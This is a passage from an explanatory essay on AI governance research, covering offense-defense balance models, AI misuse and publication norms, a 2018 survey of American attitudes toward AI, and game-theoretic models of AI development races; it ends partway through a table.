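or zero if this is negative. *B* is the number of attacking units it takes to eliminate one defending unit. A military rule of thumb says that attackers need three times the defender's strength at the point of attack, but Garfinkel and Dafoe use a *B* of 2 in their example, with ten points and room for one unit at each. Their formula gives these results for armies of equal size:

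| Size of each army | Defending units at each point | Attacking units that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When each side has two units, the attacker fills two points with one unit each. At each point it loses 0.4 of a unit, and the other 0.6 breaks through. When each side has five units, the defenders at any point can stop the largest force that fits there. Increasing both armies therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive.

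The model simplifies a lot by assuming that all points are equally easy to attack, that no reinforcements arrive during a battle, and that losses are proportional to the size of the opposing force. Garfinkel and Dafoe relax these assumptions in an appendix and find that reasonable changes don't remove the basic mechanism. Stephen Biddle and colleagues reached a similar result in 1991 with a model that had several dozen parameters.

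They also illustrate this with the Normandy landings. The Allies' deception campaign forced Germany to spread its troops over many possible landing sites, so the Allies could outnumber them on the beaches. But congestion on Sword Beach suggests that the Allies could not usefully have landed many more troops there. If both armies had been much larger, Germany could have defended every plausible site more comfortably.

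### The software model

The second model is about "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix them don't. It treats everyone with an interest in fixing the software as a single defender. If the software has *N* flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the attacker can expect to hold

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

zero days, as long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days if each side finds one flaw, 2.5 if each finds five, and 0.9 again if each finds nine. Once the defender finds all ten, there are none left.

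A toy calculation, which isn't in the paper, gives the chance that an attacker holds at least one zero day. Suppose a program has five flaws and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*. The attacker alone finds a given flaw with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance of holding at least one zero day is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))<sup>5</sup>. The last column of the table assumes instead that only half of the flaws the defender finds get patched before the attacker can use them.

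| Chance of finding each flaw | All patches applied at once | Half of patches applied in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 97% |

When defenders patch immediately, better tools first double the attacker's chances and then bring them back down, but when patching is slow, the attacker's chances keep rising. In this toy model, better tools start to favor defenders only if more than half of the flaws defenders find are patched in time.

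Garfinkel and Dafoe state three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody introduces new flaws during the period, and each side's discoveries rise in proportion to its effort until it has found everything. The model also implies that the defender patches flaws immediately, though they don't list this assumption, because any flaw the defender has found stops counting as a zero day.

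The first assumption probably makes the model understate how much automated tools help the defender, because attackers and defenders using similar tools may find many of the same flaws. The second makes the model overstate that help if companies add flaws faster than anyone finds them. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-run effect of automation is ambiguous, but that defenders would benefit decisively if tools could find a large majority of the flaws and keep ahead of new ones.

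The number of flaws also matters. If a program had 1,000 flaws and each side found 90% of them, the attacker could expect to hold 90 zero days. That is well below the peak of 250, when each side finds half, but it makes little difference to an attacker who needs only one. Defenders of large programs may therefore have to find almost every flaw before they are much safer.

There is also some evidence that real defenders are still far from this point. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers and defenders are unlikely to find the same flaws, so the defenders' fixes do little to reduce the attackers' supply. Garfinkel and Dafoe call a 2017 RAND study the most sophisticated analysis of the question so far, and say it supports Rescorla's claim without settling it. Rescorla's argument fits their model at low levels of investment, where defenders have found only a small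 share of the flaws.

### Missiles, drones and the risk of war

In both models, the attacker benefits from gaps in the defense until the defender has invested enough to cover every point. Full coverage works because defense is stronger at each point. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that OD-scaling follows if these conditions hold and the overall attack can succeed only if a local attack does.

They doubt that missile defense meets the condition of full coverage. Suppose each side fires the same number of missiles, each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and every missile that gets past the interceptors hits the defender's ship. On average, five missiles hit the ship if each side fires ten, and 50 hit it if each side fires 100. The defender would have to surround the ship with a solid wall of interceptors to reverse this trend, but interceptors that close together would get in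 each other's way. More missiles on both sides therefore seem to help only the attacker.

Drones might be different because they can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that large enough swarms of defensive drones could saturate the air around a target.

These examples make Dafoe's question harder to answer with a yes or no, because whether AI favors offense may depend on the kind of attack and on how much both sides have already invested. AI is especially likely to raise those investments, since copying a program costs much less than training another soldier or analyst.

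The traditional view, which Garfinkel and Dafoe trace to the political scientist Robert Jervis, is that a shift toward offense makes war more likely because countries feel more threatened and may attack first. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't say whether this is right. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) challenges part of this view with a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best if defense has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks with little spending on arms. They do worst if offense has an intermediate advantage, because deterrence requires heavy spending and the wars that still happen are large. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and less costly.

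If they are right, a technology that gradually moves the balance from offense to defense could make states worse off before it makes them better off. This complicates Dafoe's earlier statement that defense-biased technology brings stability, although both views support a strong defensive advantage as the best outcome.

### Malicious use and unequal defenses

The software model also simplifies by assuming a single defender, whereas banks, hospitals and households patch their computers at different speeds. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) pays more attention to these differences. The report has 26 authors, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, and is based on a workshop held at Oxford in February 2017, five months before the first draft of the agenda. It covers AI that already existed or was plausible within five years, and only deliberate harm, not accidents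 or races between developers.

Brundage and colleagues argued mainly that AI could make attacks cheaper. Attackers have often had to choose between reaching many people with a crude message and spending skilled labor on a few valuable targets. An AI system that can do the skilled work cheaply, and that its owner can copy, makes this choice less necessary. They therefore expected more people to be able to carry out existing kinds of attack, more often and against more targets. They also expected new kinds, such as imitating real people's voices and exploiting weaknesses in AI systems themselves.

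Defenders can also use cheap, scalable AI, for example to filter spam and detect malware. Brundage and colleagues don't claim to know which side will benefit more in the long run. But they suggest that governments and major corporations would be the first to adopt the new defenses, which would leave most potential victims without them.

In one of their fictional scenarios, new tools for finding software flaws make large companies safer, but criminal groups adopt the tools a year or two later and attack older phones and household devices, many of which remain vulnerable. The same technology has strengthened the companies' defenses while helping attackers target many of their customers. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result could hold for each group separately and still be misleading for society as a whole.

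In 2025 AI was used for both cyber defense and cyberattack. In August the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for automated systems that find and repair software flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws planted by the organizers and patched 43 of them. In November the AI company Anthropic reported that attackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 organizations. It said a small number of the attacks had succeeded.

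The DARPA result is encouraging because the systems could repair most of what they found, which the model requires. But writing a patch in a competition is easier than getting every owner of an old device to install one. Anthropic's report shows that attackers could also automate much of their work, though one campaign isn't enough to tell which side gained more.

### Does publishing AI research help attackers?

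Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI researchers adopt the best practices of fields such as computer security "where applicable". They also suggested studying whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication. Security researchers already do something similar when they tell a software company about a flaw and give it time to prepare a patch before they publish.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubt that computer security's disclosure practice transfers easily to AI. They begin with a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from computer security.

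OpenAI's critics used ideas from the same field to argue for openness. The team behind Grover, a system that generates fake news articles, said that malicious actors could easily build a similar system and that knowing about the threat would help defenders. Two master's students at Brown University published a replication of GPT-2 to show that withholding the original was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the value of publication depends on what each side would otherwise know and what it can do with the knowledge. Attackers gain most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Code and trained models are useful to less skilled attackers, while a scientific insight mainly helps the more capable ones. Defenders gain only if an effective solution exists and they can spread it at a reasonable cost. These last two conditions explain much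 of the difference between fields:

| What researchers publish | Is there an effective defense? | Is it easy to spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually, a patch within weeks | Yes, often through automatic updates |
| A weakness in master-key locks | Yes, giving up master keys | No, owners have to change locks by hand |
| Methods of enriching uranium | No adequate defense against nuclear bombs | There is little to spread |
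| A way to imitate voices | Sometimes, such as automatic detection | Often not, because it may require monitoring calls |

Shevlane and Dafoe's best example of why AI is different is voice imitation. Criminals had used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and too deeply ingrained to remove with an update. Because AI automates things that people normally do, Shevlane and Dafoe expect its misuse to exploit social habits more often than ordinary hacking does. Warning people doesn't fully solve the problem, since they may also start to distrust true information.

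Detection has limits too. When the Grover team used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognize, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the team trained the detector on many new examples. A free public detector could therefore help attackers improve. A large technology company that needs to defend its platform may also be able to make the relevant discovery itself, in which case publication would help it little.

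Shevlane and Dafoe argue that an individual researcher can't justify publishing with the common reply that someone else will soon publish the same result, because everyone could give the same excuse. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. This is a good test for setting a norm, but it doesn't settle what a researcher should do if others are certain to ignore the norm.

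"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publication will do more to help misuse than to prevent it in "a significant fraction of cases". The paper doesn't estimate that fraction or measure what happened after particular papers came out, so the conclusion rests on reasoning about how hard social habits are to change. It also leaves out other benefits of open research, including economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories, which could justify publishing a result even if doing so makes misuse somewhat easier.

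The argument is weakest for AI that finds flaws in software. Defenders can often patch those flaws, so the lessons of computer security should apply better there than to voice imitation or fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe allow for such differences and advise the AI community to be ready to judge each strand of research on its merits.

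## Domestic politics and the survey of American opinion

AI can shift power within a country as well as between countries. In his chapter on domestic and mass politics, Dafoe asks how AI might affect elections, a free press, jobs and public opinion. He argues that these effects matter for extreme risks because they bear on whether democracy lasts, the character of the governments that will compete over AI (notably China's and the United States'), and which global institutions are feasible.

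### Six factors behind a form of government

Dafoe lists six factors that he thinks largely determine how liberal and democratic a government is. The table gives examples from the agenda of how AI could push each factor one way or the other.

| Factor | How AI could concentrate power | How AI could spread power |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of wealth | Income moves from workers to owners of capital | Voters demand redistribution from AI monopolies |
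| Surveillance | Governments learn people's behavior and contacts | Monitoring makes officials more accountable |
| Repression | Autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might refuse orders | No example |
| Persuasion | States influence opinion cheaply and on a large scale | Filters help people avoid unreliable news |
| Personal advisors | No example | Citizens take part in politics better informed |
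| Collective action | States find and disrupt opposition groups | Supporters of neglected causes find each other |

The argument about wealth depends on who owns capital. Suppose the richest tenth of a population earns 30% of all wages and 70% of all capital income. If wages make up 60% of national income, this group receives 46% of the total. If AI reduces wages to 30% of national income, the group's share rises to 58%, even though nobody's share of wages or capital has changed.

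Dafoe's example of collective action is a voter who would support a third-party candidate if 40% of the other voters agreed to do so. Under American voting rules, a person who does this alone usually wastes their vote, so a candidate whom nearly half the country prefers can still get very few votes. Software could collect these conditional promises and notify everyone when there were enough of them. A simple website could count the promises, but AI might help find the supporters.

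The order in which these technologies arrive also matters. Dafoe thought that a good personal advisor might require something close to AGI and so come late. Surveillance needs much less advanced AI, so on that view rulers would have it years before citizens had good advisors. Chatbots that can explain a tax bill to a voter have arrived sooner than he expected, which weakens the argument somewhat, though well-informed citizens still can't do much against a police state.

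### Sputnik and public opinion

Governments also have to deal with what the public thinks of AI itself. Dafoe's main example is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration, which didn't want a space race, tried to persuade people that the satellite was unimportant. Yet within months the United States had reoriented its technology policy and created ARPA, now called DARPA. Dafoe concludes that public opinion doesn't simply reflect what elites want.

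The Sputnik example better supports a weaker conclusion, that the public may have overruled President Eisenhower partly because other politicians encouraged it to. American elites were divided, and Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, began hearings on the missile and satellite programs in November 1957. For AI, this suggests watching for politicians who would gain from an alarming event, as well as for the event itself.

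Dafoe mostly treats strong public reactions as a danger. He asks what could lead to "overly reactive policy and regulation", and his lecture slides list "fearful backlash; clumsy policy" among the problems of domestic politics (Dafoe 2019). But he also sees public agreement as a condition for using AI well. In the MIT Technology Review article *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it*, he said society needed "a broad legitimate consensus" about what it was going to undertake.

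### How the survey worked

That article was about a survey in which Dafoe and Baobao Zhang asked 2,000 American adults about AI and its governance. They reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019).

The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its online panel between 6 and 14 June 2018. It kept the 2,000 who best matched a sample from the Census Bureau's 2016 American Community Survey in gender, age, race and education. YouGov then weighted the answers so that members of underrepresented groups counted for more, and adjusted the weights to match the 2016 presidential vote. The matching and weighting make the sample resemble the country in those respects, but people who join online panels may still be unusually comfortable with technology.

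Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which limits the temptation to search the data for striking results. The Center for the Governance of AI later made the data and code public.

The interviews took place 11 months after the first draft of the agenda and about ten weeks before version 1.0. Zhang and Dafoe had already run a pilot on 13 and 14 July 2017, the month of the first draft, so they were working on public opinion when Dafoe was first writing the agenda.

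### Support for AI and trust in its developers

Zhang and Dafoe first told respondents that AI means computer systems that "perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence". Each respondent then saw five applications drawn at random from a list of 14. When asked about "the development of AI", 41% supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% did neither and 10% didn't know.

The list included translation, diagnosing diseases and blocking spam, but not weapons or decisions about hiring or prison sentences. Including those would probably have made the answers less favorable.

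Support varied a lot between groups. It was 57% among college graduates and 29% among people with a high-school education or less. It was 59% in households earning over $100,000 and 33% in those earning under $30,000, and 47% among men and 35% among women. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less enthusiastic. In a regression with all the demographic variables, however, the strongest predictor of support was experience with programming or computer science.

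A much larger majority, 82%, agreed that AI, robots or both "require careful management". To test whether wording affected the answers, a third of respondents were shown the statement about AI, a third about robots and a third about both. The differences were too small to distinguish from chance. In a 2017 European Union survey, 88% agreed with the version about both.

Few people would oppose "careful management", and the statement contains nothing about regulation or who should do the managing. MIT Technology Review's headline that Americans "want to regulate AI" is therefore a stronger claim than answers to this question can support.

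Zhang and Dafoe asked about trust separately. Each respondent rated five randomly chosen organizations on developing AI "in the best interests of the public", and five on managing its development and use. The table shows the percentage of respondents who had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in each organization. A dash means they didn't ask.

| Organization | Develop AI | Manage AI |
|---|---|---|
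| University researchers | 50 | – |
| US military | 49 | – |
| Technology companies in general | 44 | 42 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 38 |
| Google | 39 | 33 |
| Partnership on AI, an association of companies, academics and civil society groups | – | 39 |
| United Nations | – | 29 |
| US federal government | – | 27 |
| Facebook | 19 | 21 |

Between about 600 and 830 people rated each organization, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the 15-point gap between technology companies and the federal government is too large for that. The public trusted the companies more, which is awkward for anyone hoping that governments will restrain them. Facebook was the exception. The survey took place a few months after the press reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

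People who distrust scientists and regulators also tend to oppose genetically modified food. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) found that trust in the organizations involved didn't predict support for developing AI. Perhaps many people in 2018 didn't yet associate AI with particular companies. In another question, only 36% of those asked thought Google Search used AI, and 28% thought Netflix or Amazon recommendations did.

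### Thirteen governance challenges

Zhang and Dafoe also described five of 13 problems to each respondent. They asked how likely each problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, and how important it was, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very), for companies and governments to manage it carefully. The table shows the average answers for nine of the problems.

| Challenge | Likelihood in the US | Importance |
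|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 67% | 2.62 |
| Cyberattacks | 66% | 2.59 |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 2.58 |
| Surveillance | 69% | 2.56 |
| Alignment with human values | 60% | 2.55 |
| Fake and harmful online content | 69% | 2.53 |
| US–China arms race | 60% | 2.52 |
| Unemployment from automation | 62% | 2.50 |
| Failure of critical AI systems | 55% | 2.47 |

The importance scores of all 13 challenges fall within 0.15 points of each other. Respondents could rate every danger they read about as very important, so they had little reason to rank the dangers. Asking them to divide a fixed budget among the challenges would have revealed more about their priorities. Ratings differed more by age than by challenge. About 85% of the oldest respondents called the challenges very important, compared with 40% of those under 38.

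Critical system failures, the problem closest to Dafoe's extreme risks, received the lowest score. Their description mentioned accidents that might kill 10% or more of humanity, while the description of alignment mentioned AI systems "physically harming people". Zhang and Dafoe think respondents gave less weight to disasters they considered unlikely. If so, a politician seeking public support for AI safety would do better to start with privacy and cyberattacks than with extinction.

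### What Americans expected from advanced AI

Zhang and Dafoe defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of existing by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the forecasts with the method that Grace and colleagues had applied to AI researchers' forecasts, the chance reached 50% in 2026, 35 years earlier than in the researchers' combined forecast.

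Part of the gap may come from the definitions, because the researchers had to imagine machines better than everyone at every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubt this, and say their 2017 pilot produced similar results with the researchers' definition. But the pilot question they print in effect asks about systems as successful as an average person, which is an easier standard, so the pilot doesn't show whether the definitions contributed to the gap.

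There is also reason not to take the public's percentages literally. Respondents estimated the likelihood of 15 global risks, such as food crises and the use of weapons of mass destruction, each defined as seriously harming at least a tenth of the world's population. Their average answers imply that about eight of the 15 would happen within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that people tended to choose answers near the middle of the scale, and they may have done the same when asked about machine intelligence.

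Among respondents, 31% favored building such machines and 27% opposed it. 26% expected the long-run effect on humanity to be good or extremely good, and 34% expected it to be bad or extremely bad, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". The 12% is the share of respondents who chose that answer, not an estimate of the probability of extinction. Someone who saw a 30% chance of extinction and a 70% chance of a wonderful future could reasonably have chosen "extremely good".

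### The arms race experiment

The most ambitious experiment tested whether a short news article could change opinions about competition with China. All participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. One group read only this. A second also read that America must stay ahead. The other two groups read the same warning about catastrophic accidents, followed in one group by a quotation from Elon Musk about a third world war and in the other by one from Stephen Hawking about AI's dangers and its potential for good.

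All groups then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and the other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages.

| Article | Respondents | Agree with investing | Agree with cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 510 | 49% | 49% |
| Staying ahead of China | 505 | 48% | 46% |
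| Warning with Musk quotation | 493 | 46% | 50% |
| Warning with Hawking quotation | 492 | 50% | 51% |

Only the warning with the Musk quotation had a statistically significant effect, which was to reduce support for investing. Zhang and Dafoe report a 27% fall, but the share of respondents who agreed fell by only about three percentage points. The 27% seems to refer to the average score on a scale from −2 to 2, which fell from about 0.61 to 0.45 when recalculated from the published answers.

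Even this small effect is doubtful. The Hawking group read the same warning and showed no significant change, so either the quotation made the difference or the result was due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect, at least one comparison would still be significant at the usual 5% level roughly one time in four.

Many people also saw no conflict between the two policies. Answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), although each statement mentioned a downside for the other goal.

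### An early survey and later polls

Most respondents in 2018 had never knowingly talked to an AI system more capable than Siri. Their answers are good evidence of which groups started out hopeful or wary and whom they trusted at the time, but poor evidence of how people would react to a major event. A 1956 poll about satellites would have been a similarly poor guide to public opinion in the months after Sputnik.

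In the agenda, Dafoe suggests two better methods: asking people about specific scenarios and studying groups that have already experienced something others may face later. He cites research on 17 European countries showing that people with more automatable jobs more strongly supported redistribution. Such studies measure the response to a real threat, though people in automatable jobs differ from others in many ways.

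Later polls suggest that Americans have become more worried, but the wording is rarely the same:

- **Regulation.** In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. This is close to the 82% who favored "careful management" in 2018, but the newer question names the government and a cost, so it is much stronger evidence of support for regulation.
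- **General attitude.** In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% more excited than concerned. A concerned person may still support developing AI, so these figures can't be set against the 41% and 22% of 2018. Pew's own question is a better guide to the trend, and the concerned share had been 37% in 2021.
- **Jobs.** In 2018, 52% disagreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated within 20 years, and 26% didn't know. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years. People who expected no change could have disagreed with the 2018 statement, so the rise in pessimism may be larger than 12 points.

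### The factors that received less attention

The survey measured how worried people were about surveillance and manipulation, but not how either affects a government. GovAI's researchers covered some of this elsewhere. Garfinkel reviewed cryptographic methods that might let police search data for evidence of a crime without seeing the rest of it. Brundage and colleagues discussed propaganda and surveillance as misuses of AI, and others worked on sharing AI profits. The researchers discussed repression only briefly, and none of the group's best-known early studies was mainly about personal advisors or collective action.

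Other researchers have since studied repression. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can make repression cheaper and more precise, at least in the short run, but doubt that rulers can use it to predict and prevent opposition on a large scale. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes how the Chinese authorities in Xinjiang combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population. Dafoe's concern about surveillance was therefore well founded, but it remains much harder to test his concern that surveillance could keep a regime in power indefinitely.

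Researchers have now run experiments on the other two factors as well. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that people discussing divisive political questions preferred an AI system's summary of their common ground to a human mediator's 56% of the time. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a personal advisor could leave a voter more confident but less well informed.

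## Does a close race make AI development more dangerous?

An event like Sputnik could push governments into a race to develop AI. In the agenda, Dafoe defines a technology race as a competition with large gains from being ahead. The competitors have strong incentives to give up safety, transparency or democracy for a better chance of winning. He calls it plausible that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is smaller, and asks whether this conclusion is robust.

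Dafoe reasons that if close races are the most dangerous, AI leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading, for instance by publishing less research. But if the greater danger comes from a rival that has fallen behind, the same secrecy could do harm. His footnotes cite one model in which a small lead is dangerous and another, by the economist Johannes Hörner, in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart. However, the firms in Hörner's model choose only how hard to work, not how careful to be.

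### A model of teams that can skimp on safety

The model in which a small lead is dangerous comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a Future of Humanity Institute report that was published in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, wins.

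The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth just under *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore holds back as long as

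*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants the highest safety level at which it still wins, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The laggard could overtake with a safety level just under 0.1, but conceding is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the laggard gains nothing by trying. If the lead is 0.4 instead, the leader chooses 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

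This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result. They also give the overall risk for two teams as 1 − µ/(3*e*) when µ is less than *e*. The derivation gives the same formula, because the average gap between two random capabilities is µ/3, which makes the average safety level µ/(3*e*).

In this version of the model, a larger lead always means more safety, until the lead is large enough for complete safety. The laggard never wins, and it does harm only because the leader has to guard against it.

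### Why more information can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
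|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety improves that chance a little but makes its AI more dangerous in all the cases where it would have won anyway. When two teams know they are close, however, even a tiny cut can decide the race, so each has a reason to cut more than the other.

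Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know both capabilities or only their own depends on enmity and on µ. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, even strong teams take large risks if they are close in capability. As µ grows, the chance that two teams are close falls, but the chance that both are weak falls faster. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge when µ is large.

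These results also limit what the model implies about close races. With two teams, a team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. It doesn't know the gap between the teams and so can't respond to it, which means a winner with a given capability is equally safe whether its rival is just behind or far behind. Dafoe recognizes this issue when he asks how confident a leading team can be about its rivals' performance.

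Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. With an enmity of 1, a µ of 2 and no information, two teams are completely safe, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because adding teams then makes it less likely that a weak and reckless one wins.

### When luck matters

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Trager had visited Oxford in 2019, according to GovAI's annual report for that year. In their model, two states compete, and the first state wins with probability

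1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub>)))

Here *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state whose *k* is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 5 and a 99% chance if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, luck stops affecting the outcome, and the leader again chooses a safety level of min(1, Δ/*e*).

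With luck, even a dead heat can be safe. If two equally capable states know they are equal, solving the model's equations gives each a safety level of

*s* = min(1, 2/(*me*))

With an enmity of 0.9, both states choose complete safety if *m* is 2, because cutting safety would hardly change who wins. They choose a safety level of about 0.44 if *m* is 5 and about 0.11 if *m* is 20. In a simulation, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger peaks when the two states are equal, provided that the race is decisive enough to be dangerous and the capabilities are public. This supports Dafoe's proposition under narrower conditions.

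They also qualify the finding that information is harmful. When both states' capabilities are public, a state can see that its rival is too far behind to matter, or a weak state can see that cutting corners is hopeless. In their example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge if *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous if it is above.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. An accurate count of Soviet missiles might have prevented much of this buildup.

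The case is good evidence that a perceived gap can drive a race, but weaker evidence about safety, because a rapid buildup isn't the same as careless engineering. The example of increasing decisiveness has a similar weakness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates were much better, and the United States was working in secret and in a hurry. But by then it had also entered the war, so either greater enmity or greater certainty about the bomb could explain the change.

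The basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but several AI companies may deploy dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's precautions count. If they count as much as the winner's, and if enmity is 1 and nobody knows any capabilities, then each state chooses half as much safety as in the basic model, unless it would still choose complete safety. This is because each state bears all the lost performance from its own precautions but gets only half of their benefit.

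### The frustrated laggard

A state that has fallen behind may gamble on a technology it doesn't understand. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models this possibility. In its model, two states learn about a technology at random speeds and pass through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level the technology is safe and sure to work, which gives states a reason to wait.

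A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how falling behind can be more dangerous than being level. Suppose each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −*e* if it loses the race, and 0 if it wins. One attempt to deploy has a 30% chance of ending the race, by victory or disaster. The risk of disaster is 10% for a state that is behind, but only 1% once it has caught up and understands the same technology better. A state that waits expects to lose 80% of the time if it is behind and 50% if it is level.

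The expected loss from one attempt is the risk of disaster plus 70% of the loss from waiting, since there is a 70% chance that the race continues.

| Position | Enmity | Cost of waiting | Cost of one attempt | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.27 | Wait |
| Level | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.12 | Deploy at 1% risk |
| Behind | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.60 | Deploy at 10% risk |
| Level | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.33 | Deploy at 1% risk |

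A state that catches up becomes more dangerous when enmity is low, because it starts to deploy AI. When enmity is high, catching up makes it less dangerous because it no longer has to risk deploying AI it barely understands.

The full model leads to the same pattern under certain conditions, including a low risk from the weaker version and a moderate risk from the most powerful one. It also lets a leader that expects the laggard to gamble deploy early itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The laggard gives up if its technology is too poor to give it a decent chance of winning, and the danger is often lowest then.

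Stafford and colleagues compare risks in the safest equilibrium they can find, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies that neither state wants to change alone. The risk between real rivals could easily be higher.

The second result concerns safety research. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if each use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, they never use it before someone has mastered the technology. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further reductions would help, because the states would already be using the powerful version. This is a reason to be wary of small improvements that make a very dangerous system look acceptable, though not an argument against safety research in general.

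### Is the conclusion robust?

Dafoe's proposition isn't robust, because reasonable changes to the assumptions can weaken or reverse it.

| Assumption | Is a closer race more dangerous? |
|---|---|
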